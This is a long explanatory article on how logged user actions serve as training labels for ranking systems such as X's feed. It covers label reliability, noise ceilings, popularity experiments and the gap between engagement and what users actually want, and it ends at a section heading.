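# Recorded behaviour as ground truth for predictive systems, and why it fails as a guide to future behaviour

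## How recorded actions become the answers a model learns from

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of values that a model's builders treat as correct when they train and score the model. In many predictive systems, those values are records of what people did. A social media company logs who liked or replied to a post, a shop logs purchases, and a police department logs arrests. Each can train a model to predict the next entry in its log. The prediction then influences which posts a person sees, which products a shop suggests, or which streets police patrol.

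The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. A 1972 report for NASA used it for data about materials on the ground, which analysts needed to calibrate measurements from above. Suppose an analyst wants to turn a satellite image into a map of tree cover. She picks a few sites, sends someone to record what grows at each, and uses the light those sites reflect to set the rules by which a computer classifies every other pixel. She sets aside other surveyed sites to check the results. Marking a pixel as maple where no maple grows is an error of commission, and missing a stand of maples is an error of omission. She can count both kinds of error because someone visited the sites and recorded what was there. If two surveyors disagree, they can go back and look again, since the trees will still be there and the map does not affect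 them.

Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, adopted the term "ground truth". In some uses the meaning barely changed. Engineers who want a pair of cameras to judge distance can measure the same distance with a laser rangefinder and compare. The ground truth for a spam filter is less firm, because the filter learns from messages that people sorted into spam and not spam, and people sort differently. Search companies went further and inferred from clicks which results were relevant, using a log of behaviour in place of a person's inspection.

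### Learning from labelled examples

The standard way to use such a log is supervised learning, which trains a model on examples that pair features with a label. The features, x, are whatever the model may use to make its prediction. For a feed, they might include the viewer's recent actions and the post's author and text. The label, y, is the answer, such as 1 if the viewer replied and 0 if not. The model, f, is a function with many adjustable numbers that turns x into a prediction f(x), here a probability between 0 and 1.

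To adjust those numbers, the builders need a measure of how bad a prediction was. They call it the loss and write it ℓ(f(x), y). For yes/no labels a common choice is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what in fact happened. Say the model puts the chance of a reply at 0.06. If the reply comes, the loss is −ln 0.06, or about 2.81. If it does not come, the loss is −ln 0.94, or about 0.06. Training consists of changing the model's numbers, a little at a time, so as to lower the average loss over the n examples in the training set:

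(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A large model can get a low average by memorising its examples, which is no help with new ones. So the builders set some examples aside before training starts, the held-out set, and work out the same average there. That is a held-out score, and with loss a lower one is better. What the builders hope to estimate with it is a quantity they cannot compute directly:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

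E is the average over all possible pairs of features and label, and D is their distribution, meaning how often each pair occurs. D is fixed in the formula, so the training set, the held-out set and the cases the model is later used on are all assumed to come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a good held-out score is good evidence of how well the model will perform in use.

If 100 examples look identical to the model and six are labelled "replied", predicting 0.06 for all of them gives an average log loss of about 0.227. Predicting 0.20 gives 0.306, and predicting 0.01 gives 0.286. The lowest loss from any single prediction comes at 0.06, so the model minimises log loss by matching the recorded rate. The calculation doesn't include why those six people replied or whether they were glad afterwards that they had.

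### From a feed's log to training rows

Each time a platform shows someone a post, its servers can write a line with the viewer, the post and the time. When the viewer taps a button or types a reply, the app sends a second record. Engineers join the two into a table, one row for each showing of a post. An invented minute of one person's morning might look like this:

| Post | Time on screen from | Liked | Replied | Reposted | "Not interested" | Seconds in view |
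|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 08:14:02 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Provocation | 08:14:05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| News headline | 08:14:46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each action column supplies the label for a separate yes/no question, and the same features can be used for all of them. Viewing time supplies a number instead, which a model can learn to predict in much the same way. The people who build the table have to make some decisions that the table doesn't record: how long a post must stay on screen to count as shown, how long to wait for a reply before entering a 0, and how to treat a like that the viewer withdrew a second later.

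Most entries in the table are zeros. A 0 under "replied" means that no reply arrived in the time allowed. The viewer may have found the headline boring, agreed with it and had nothing to add, or stopped reading because her train arrived. A post that the platform never showed her has no row in the table.

Companies still have good reasons to build on such labels. They cost almost nothing, because the app has to send these records anyway to work. The alternative is to pay people to judge posts one by one, and a paid judge does not know what a particular stranger would want to see. The labels are also plentiful. On X, formerly Twitter, one request for the feed returns 35 posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the company's published code. With fifteen possible actions on each post, a viewer who scrolls to the bottom leaves 525 labels. The labels are also more current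 than an old survey, since this morning's log already covers this morning's news.

Recorded actions also often predict future behaviour well, because people have habits. Someone who replied to each of her cousin's last ten posts will probably reply to the eleventh, and a company can easily check this by holding back a day of the log and predicting it. A builder who gives up recorded actions as labels has to find a replacement with all of these advantages or accept losing some of them, which largely explains why the method is still standard despite its known faults.

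### X's ranking system in 2026

The most detailed public example comes from X, which first published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, when it was still Twitter. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined that release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found a standard engagement-prediction system of the sort that most large platforms run. Engagement means the actions a platform records when someone sees a post, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Models learned how to rank posts from data about past engagement rather than following rules written in the code, and Twitter withheld both the models and the data, citing privacy. Narayanan considered data much more important than code for understanding such a system, arguing that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two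 different sets of data.

Social Media Today notes that Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised regular updates to the 2023 code, but they did not come. In January 2026 the company published a rebuilt system, and PPC Land (2026) counted fifteen actions whose probability the new model predicts. The company withheld the numbers it uses to combine these predictions until a much larger release in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays a TechCrunch report in which an X vice-president says that outsiders can run the ranker themselves.

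When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. To find others, the system converts the viewer and every available post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

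The remaining posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network on which chatbots run. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. The transformer takes the sequence of the viewer's past actions and the candidate posts as input, and predicts the probability of each possible action on each post. In the description that X (2026) published with its code in May, these actions include liking, replying, reposting, quoting, opening a photo, following the author, tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August the model was making about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The design keeps candidate posts from influencing one another's predictions, so a post gets the same probabilities whatever else is in the batch.

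Recorded actions thus serve as both features and labels, with a viewer's past likes and replies used to predict her next one. X reports that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers no longer specify, for example, that a post's length or its author's popularity should count towards relevance. The model has to learn what matters to a viewer from the log, and if the log is a poor guide, little else in the model can correct it.

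The next step is a sum. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a ranking weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

These are the weights of August 2026, rounded, as Social Media Today passes them on from a Business Insider reporter who went through the code:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 |
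| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights in the table multiply probabilities that the model predicts for one particular viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. A post therefore does not earn five points for every reply it has received, although Social Media Today uses the phrase "points per action". The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is wrong for the same reason. A report that somebody filed yesterday may still matter in another way, for instance as a label in the next round of training.

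Some of the weights are large because the actions are rare. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that this reason is stated in the code, since a rare action needs a large weight for its small probability to affect the score. For example, if the model predicts a one in ten thousand chance that a viewer will report a post, the report term is −0.0234, which a like probability of about 0.047 would offset. A weight of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like therefore does not show that X values a reply ten times as much as a like. Part of the gap is a correction for frequency, and the published numbers are not enough to determine how large that part is.

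The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system then selects 50 posts, runs a last check for spam and rule-breaking, and sends out 35.

X sets the weights itself, rather than having the model learn them from the log, and changes them over time. Mick, who follows each release with the help of an AI model, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, while the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. The weights on copying a link and reporting a post stayed at 20 and −234. X also changes what the model predicts. Narayanan found no term for viewing time in the 2023 formula, but the August 2026 code gives each predicted second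 of viewing a weight of 0.004. In October, Musk outlined work on better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

All of these figures come from outsiders reading public code. Their readings agree where they overlap, which suggests they read the code correctly, but this is weaker evidence about what runs on X's servers. In its January documentation, the company called the published version "representative" of the internal one, with some differences in scaling.

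### Two posts compared

An example with invented probabilities shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose there are two candidate posts to show a viewer. Post A is a photo from a friend she follows who does not follow her back. Post B is a provocative political post from a stranger. The model predicts that she may well like Post A but do nothing else with it. For Post B, it predicts a small chance of a like, a larger chance of a reply, and a slight chance that she taps "not interested".

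| Action | Weight | Probability, A | Adds to A | Probability, B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.155 | | 0.239 |

B ranks first, even after the system cuts its score by a quarter, to 0.179, because she does not follow the author. Nearly all of B's lead comes from one cell, the 6% chance of a reply, and the sum does not account for whether replying to a provocation is a sign of interest.

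Small changes would reverse this order, though. If the model also predicted a 0.0004 chance that she would report the provocation, B's sum would fall to 0.145 before any discount and the photo would win. The photo would also win if the friend followed her back. X began to favour posts between mutual followers in July, and Hutchinson (2026) argues in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that this change should not have been needed. The August code gives original posts by mutual followers a reply weight of 20 instead of 5, which would raise A to 0.305. The model had access to the whole log of engagement but evidently did not show people enough of their friends' posts to satisfy the company, so someone added a rule by hand.

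The ranking can also change while the posts, the viewer and the predictions stay the same, because X alters the weights. With Mick's December weights for a like and for "not interested", and the August weights for the rest, A scores 0.197 and B scores 0.220, or 0.165 after the discount. The friend's photo now ranks first.

B can come first under the August weights even if nobody at X likes provocations. A researcher commenting in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Musk need not have his programmers write his worldview into the algorithm because it is enough that the AI has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That may be right, but the January code could not establish it, since the release contained neither the trained model nor the data. The published design shows only that if provocations draw replies in the log, a well-trained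 model will predict replies to provocations, and the sum will use that prediction to rank them near the top of the feed.

Whether the place is deserved depends on more than the arithmetic. To go from a log of past actions to a ranking that serves people tomorrow, a builder has to rely on four assumptions, all of which came fairly cheap to the analyst with her maples:

1. A true label exists: for each viewer and each post there is a correct answer, and the log holds it.
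2. Scores show when the model has reached that answer, so a better held-out score means a better model.
3. Behaviour repeats across contexts, so what people did when the platform recorded them is what they will do at another time and in another setting.
4. The predictions leave the behaviour unchanged, so people go on posting and replying as they would have done if the model had never ranked anything.

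## Checking whether a true label exists

Whether a correct answer exists for each viewer and each post depends on what the builders want to predict. The target may be a physical fact, a later event, a judgement people disagree about, or a mental state, and what counts as correct could differ for each.

When a label records a physical fact, such as whether maples grow on a site or whether a mushroom is poisonous, the state of the site or the mushroom determines the correct answer. That answer exists even if finding it is expensive and every label on file is wrong.

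Some systems predict a later event, such as whether a viewer will reply to a post or a borrower will miss a payment. Once the builders have defined the event and set a deadline, the correct answer is whether it happens by then. The log records one outcome per case and no probabilities, so one viewer's outcome can't show whether a prediction of 6% was right. The builders have to gather many predictions of about 6% and check whether the event happened in about six of every hundred cases.

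A true label is harder to establish for a judgement. If people disagree about whether a post is hateful, the correct answer could be the ruling of a moderator who applies a written policy, the majority view, or the share of people who would call it hateful. These answers can differ, and nothing in the post determines which one to use.

The viewer is the obvious authority on her own mental states, such as whether she found a post interesting, but she may be unsure, forget, or answer differently tomorrow. The best candidates for a correct answer are what she would say at a specified moment and her average answer if someone could ask her many times.

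In the feed's log, "replied" is a later event, and the log nearly always records it correctly. If the company wants to know whether she was interested, its target is a mental state, and the reply is only a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one.

### The argument that people construct every ground truth

Even for physical facts, people have to make the labels. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that every ground truth is a human construction. Before any label exists, people have decided where and when to observe, which features to record, who lists the possible labels and who applies them. Different decisions would have produced a different dataset for the same task, and perhaps a different verdict on the same model. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months among AI teams as a scholar and technician,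 makes a similar case in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). He uses "ground-truthing" for building such datasets and using them to design and vouch for algorithms. He argues that because the dataset defines what the algorithm is supposed to produce, the algorithm inherits the limits and cultural assumptions of the dataset's builders.

Högberg and her co-authors describe a case in which researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. The researchers then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. Some gain of this sort is automatic. If a model confuses two kinds of sand and the new list has only one class for sand, the error disappears without any new knowledge of the terrain. With only one class for everything, accuracy would be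 100%. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which of the two sets of labels is right without knowing what the labels will be used for. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide how far they need to trust the classifier and which of the 14 distinctions they can do without.

The example of fresh craters fits the argument less well. In a catalogue of Martian impacts, a crater counted as fresh if the archive held an image of the spot without the crater and a later image with it. Some recent craters were therefore probably labelled "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the ground beforehand. Calling this a mistake assumes that each impact happened on some date, whatever the archive contains. People constructed the label for a crater that was already there, so the word "every" in the argument is safe if it refers to datasets but too strong if it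 refers to the things they describe.

One can also reply that a constructed label may still be good or bad for a purpose, and that this is what a builder needs to know. Högberg and colleagues more or less agree. They call ground-truthing a necessary step and ask for "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a stated context. One of their own cases, a much-used dataset of mushrooms, supports this reply. Its labels came from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the "poisonous" class. That is sensible for someone deciding what to eat but poor for someone studying which features go with toxins, who can't correct the problem from the dataset because it doesn't record which mushrooms were unknown. A poor fit can also hurt a model's performance. In another case they cite, undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans easier to work with than real scans, and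 a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected ones.

Högberg and colleagues also argue that more data would not solve the problem, which seems right for some decisions but not others. More images of Mars would let researchers date more craters, but no number of images can show whether to use 5 classes or 14.

### When people disagree with one another

Researchers can measure how far a judgement depends on the person making it. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) reports 1,120 judgements by 56 people of tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. Twitter's definition of hate speech was given to 25 of them to read first, and the other 31 did not read it. Agreement was very low, between 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One person's label therefore gave little information about what another person would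 say. Yet the percentage of people who called a given tweet hate speech was similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.895 across tweets.

This result suggests that the true label could be the proportion of people who choose it. If seven people in ten call a tweet hateful, the builders can use 0.7 as the label, and a different group will probably give a similar figure. Builders usually take a majority vote and record a plain "yes", which makes a seven-to-three split look the same as a unanimous one. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, argues for keeping such differences and prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. People may differ because a text is ambiguous, because several answers are correct, or because someone was careless.

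Low agreement does not prove that there is no correct answer. Annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached an agreement of 0.50 on a similar scale when sorting social media posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, compared with 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams. Whether a post is a scam is close to a matter of fact, since its author either means to cheat people or does not, but the annotators could not see the author's intentions and had to guess. (Measures of this kind also tend to come out low for rare categories, so these figures may exaggerate how much agreement differed.) Builders therefore have to consider what a label refers to when deciding whether a true label exists, rather than rely on agreement figures.

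### When people disagree with themselves

Questions about personal taste can be checked by asking the same person twice. Nobody expects two people to name the same favourite ice cream, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out, but we can expect each of them to name the same flavour both times. If a person's two answers differ, a model that predicts one correctly will still get the other wrong.

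Will Hill and his colleagues at Bellcore, a telephone research company, ran this check on an early film recommender that worked by email (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995, *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*). Users rated films from 1 to 10. The researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same list again six weeks after their first ratings. Twenty-two replied, and the researchers dropped three whose second ratings matched the first so perfectly that they were evidently copies. For the remaining 19, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell exactly together.

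That is a small group of volunteers, and people willing to rate a long list of films twice may have more consistent opinions than most. Some may also have remembered their first ratings. Either effect would make 0.83 too high as an estimate for users in general. Later researchers treated the problem as a standard one for recommenders. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, for example, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) set out to evaluate the noise in users' ratings.

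*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how much annotators disagreed with themselves and with one another. They used a five-point scale to compare pairs of language model responses in form, in meaning and overall. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 of a point on average. Different annotators agreed with one another much less, particularly about meaning, where the correlation between them was 0.445. Each person's answers were therefore fairly steady but differed from other people's. A model can use the annotator's identity to help predict a label like that, and without this information it will look worse than it is.

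### Deriving the noise ceiling

From figures for consistency one can work out the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how inconsistent the labels are. Take a yes/no question, such as whether a post interested the viewer, and suppose that two independent answers by the same person agree 80% of the time. Let p be the probability that she gives her more usual answer. Two answers agree if both are the usual one, which has probability p², or if both are the unusual one, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

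p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.1 = 0, and the solution above one half is p = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887. The best a model can do is predict her usual answer every time, which will match a fresh answer 88.7% of the time. A model that scores 88% on such labels has almost nothing left to learn from them, even though it gets about one answer in eight wrong.

The calculation treats her as equally consistent about every post, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer on 60% of posts and tosses a coin on the other 40%. Her answers still agree 80% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the best model now matches only 80% of her new answers, because it is right about all of the first group and half of the second. For a given rate of agreement, differences in consistency between posts can lower the ceiling but not raise it, so the true ceiling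 lies between 0.80 and 0.887.

Memory is a bigger problem in practice. If she recalls her first answer and repeats it, the two answers are not independent, and the ceiling will look higher than it is. The estimated ceiling can also be too low. If she likes long posts in the evening but not in the morning, some of her apparent inconsistency comes from the time of day, and a model that takes the time of day as an input can exceed a ceiling calculated without it.

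For ratings on a scale, Hill and colleagues used the same reasoning with correlations. Suppose each rating is the sum of a steady opinion T and a random error e, with errors that are independent and equally large on both occasions. The correlation between the two ratings is then the share of their variance that comes from the opinion:

r(first rating, second rating) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)) = 0.83

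The correlation between the opinion itself and one rating is the square root of that share, √0.83 or about 0.91, because the error enters once instead of twice. A system that knew everyone's steady opinion would therefore predict their ratings with that correlation. The recommender that Hill and colleagues built reached 0.62, and the ratings of two nationally known film critics reached 0.22, so in 1995 there was still plenty of room for better models.

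*Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) notes that many new algorithms predicted film ratings with an average error of 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and that old and new algorithms performed about equally well when properly tuned. It raises the possibility that the field was approaching a "magic barrier" set by the natural variability of ratings. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines this barrier as the lowest error that any recommender can be expected to reach, and estimates it through a study of users on a commercial film site. Similar error rates across algorithms are only weak evidence of a barrier, because the algorithms might all share the same fault. Asking people to rate the same items twice is a more direct test.

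Labels can be false even when the ceiling is high. Someone who calls the same scam genuine every time is consistent, so a model can learn to predict her wrong answer perfectly.

### Popularity in eight separate worlds

A song's popularity is a plausible label because it is a later event and anyone can count downloads. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much such a count depends on the song. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Visitors chose a song to play, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

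The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs first.

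For each song, Salganik and his co-authors compared its share of all downloads between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. Some difference would arise by chance, because each world had only about 700 visitors and, in the first experiment, about 17 downloads per song. To estimate how much, the researchers split the independent group into random halves of about 700 and measured the difference between those. The worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with more going to the leading songs. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where other visitors' choices were hard to miss.

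Quality still affected a song's success. The researchers measured quality by how well a song did in the independent group, where listeners could not see what others had downloaded. On average, better songs also did better in the eight worlds. The best never did very badly in any world and the worst never became big hits, but songs in the middle could finish almost anywhere. Downloads also gave some indication of what listeners liked. *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a song's average star rating and the chance that someone who played it downloaded it, although most of those raters had already seen the download counts.

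Suppose someone trains a model to recognise popular songs, using labels from one world. Every label correctly records whether a song reached the top ten there. In another world with the same songs and the same sort of listeners, many labels would differ, and Salganik and colleagues argue that no further knowledge of the songs or the listeners could remove this uncertainty. "Popular" describes a song together with one particular run of events, and it is a good guide to the song itself only at the extremes.

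A real platform's log records only one run of events, so its engineers cannot learn from the log alone how many of their labels would be the same in a second run. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, than on their own website. Charts today also reflect platforms' own selections. UC Davis reports on a study of TikTok and Spotify in which listeners' preferences only partly explained which songs became hits.

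### Collecting the label twice

Builders can find out how far these problems affect their own labels by collecting them under two conditions and comparing the results. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this with five conditions in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 people to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions, and only the layout of the task differed. In one layout, both questions appeared on a single screen. In another, people checked all their tweets for hate speech, then checked them again for offensive language. The researchers assigned people to layouts at random, and three people judged each tweet in each layout.

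When annotators answered the questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen, 26.8% of their judgements were "hate speech". When hate speech was a separate first pass, 33.5% were. The share for offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. We can't tell from the tweets which percentage is correct. Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations. If a true label exists, the layout adds noise to it. If the answers under each layout are equally valid, the researchers changed the concept when they designed the screen.

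They also trained separate models on the labels from each layout. For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.75 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The labels themselves, taken as the majority view of the three people, agreed less, at 0.48 to 0.60. Builders who compared only the models would therefore have missed much of the disagreement between the labels.

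Some of that disagreement was not caused by layout, because two sets of three people would have differed somewhat even with identical screens. A builder should therefore collect labels twice under one condition and once under another. If labels agree 80% of the time when the condition stays the same and 70% of the time when it changes, the 20% disagreement under the same condition is the ordinary inconsistency of the answers, and the additional ten points are the effect of the condition.

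The condition to vary depends on the target. For replies, engineers can extend the deadline from an hour to a day and count how many labels change from 0 to 1. For judgements, they can ask a different group of people or reword the question. For interest in a post, they can ask a viewer straight away and again the next evening. For popularity, they can divide users at random into two groups that see only their own group's counts, as in Music Lab. If the labels hardly change, the choice of condition matters little. If they change a lot, the engineers can choose the condition closest to the one in which they will use the model, or construct several ground truths and compare the results on each, as Högberg and colleagues recommend.

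## Choosing which action should stand for what people want

Suppose a platform's engineers collect reply labels under two deadlines and find that hardly any of them change. They can be confident that they are recording replies, but they still have to decide whether replies are the right thing to predict. If the company wants to show each viewer what interests her, somebody has to choose a recorded action, or a weighted mixture of actions, to stand for interest. Consistent labels don't settle that choice, because a viewer who replies to every provocation and regrets it every time also produces consistent labels.

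Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, which they wrote with Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan, give that name to any task whose goal involves a mental state that behavioural data do not directly measure. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew cannot see what is around them and know only how long a sound takes to come back. Because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, the crew can work backwards from the time to a distance. To work backwards from a click to a preference, a builder would need a similar account of how preferences lead to clicks. Few builders look for one, because a click already looks like a choice. (A company that wants clicks for their own sake has no inversion problem, since its label is its goal.)

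Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. It never runs out of milk, and it sometimes orders a new food that he turns out to like. But he also finishes any bag of Doritos he can see, and until now he has limited this by buying only small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags and keeps reordering them, so he eats far more Doritos than he wants to. Its predictions about his eating are all correct. The manufacturer isn't exploiting him either, because it profits only if he is happy enough with the pantry to buy another or recommend it. More data on his eating would improve the predictions without helping him.

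His behaviour did once contain the missing information. When he picked the small bag in the shop, he was acting on what he wanted for himself, and a pantry trained on his shopping instead of his snacking would have done better. How well such a system works therefore depends heavily on which action the builder records.

### The same substitution in medicine

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also see inversion problems in systems that automate experts' work. A model that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, so it predicts what a radiologist would say. Its builders want a radiologist's considered judgement, which may differ from what a tired one writes down. Radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Yet Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no such system that accounts for fatigue, and the data typically don't include how long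 the radiologist had been working.

A label can also miss its target when the target is not a mental state. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software predicted cost, which insurers already record. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking its scores against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem.

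Combining many labels, as X does with its weighted sum, does not always solve the problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan distinguish an inversion problem from the familiar problem of balancing several measurable goals, such as a short drive and low fuel use. If none of the recorded actions measures what the user wants, there may be no weights that recover it. They do see a use for recording several actions, because some are more automatic than others. If people click on a certain kind of post but rarely read it to the end, their clicks may not reflect their preferences.

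### A model of a divided user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) had already modelled the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They imagine a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. Any failure in the model therefore comes from how the platform interprets behaviour, not from greed.

In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. If the current post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes over whenever a post doesn't appeal to system 1. System 2's preferences count as what the user really wants.

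The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value to system 2 of a post, for as long as it still wants posts.
- W is what the user could have got from the same moment spent elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that system 2 wants another. The authors call this the content's span.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to system 1. They call this moreishness, after food that makes people want one more bite.

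A session has two phases. While system 2 still wants posts, each one brings a net gain of v − W on average, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when system 1 loses interest. That takes p/(1 − p) further posts on average, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases together gives:

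expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The quantity p/(1 − p) increases the length of a session, and W times that quantity reduces its value. If the expected value is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so session length and value are both zero.

Here are some invented numbers, with W = 1 and v = 1.5:

| Content | p | q | Posts per session | Value to the user |
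|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Longer span | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Some moreishness | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreishness | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Still more | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the number of posts per session. Two different changes to the content each raise that number from 5 to 6, but one makes the user better off and the other reduces the value she gets by two fifths. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen to a maximum of 7.5 posts, at which point she gets no value from them. Any further increase makes her quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This would confuse a team that had seen engagement rise until she left.

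A moreish post may also be worth a person's time. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, and q stays at 0.8. As p rises, the value of a session climbs from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0, when p is 0.55 and the average session is 6.2 posts long. After that, the value falls as sessions keep lengthening, and it reaches zero when they average 11.9 posts. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until sessions average 6.2 posts, and session lengths alone don't show when that point has been passed.

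Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value per post. The second case can arise even if the user has no impulsive side. Suppose one short video, worth 6 to her, shows her how to mend a tap and leaves her no reason to watch another. Her session is one video long and has a net value of 5. A platform that maximises viewing will instead choose a drawn-out series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, which keeps her for five videos and has a net value of 2.5.

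They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p never exceeds a, and v always lies within b of some figure v₀, the user loses at most

2b × L + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where L is the expected length of the session that would be best for her. With a and b both 0.05, v₀ = 1.5 and L = 5, the most she can lose is about 0.58, out of a session worth roughly 2.5. A feed that mixes friends' photos with political provocations probably doesn't meet either condition.

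Opening the app, coming back after a break and choosing whom to follow may be better evidence of what people want than what they do halfway down the feed, because these choices are more deliberate. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, growing moreishness is a likely reason. The platform can also suggest a break during a session. People who still want posts will carry on after it, but those who were scrolling only on impulse will tend to leave, so many departures after breaks are a sign of moreish content.

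The paper does not test this theory on data. The theory assumes that posts are independent, that people can estimate in advance what a visit will be worth, and that the platform does not change their tastes. It also stipulates which of the two selves counts. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos was a good evening, whatever the viewer says about it the next morning, will reject that premise, and much of the argument about welfare depends on it.

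### What Twitter users said they wanted

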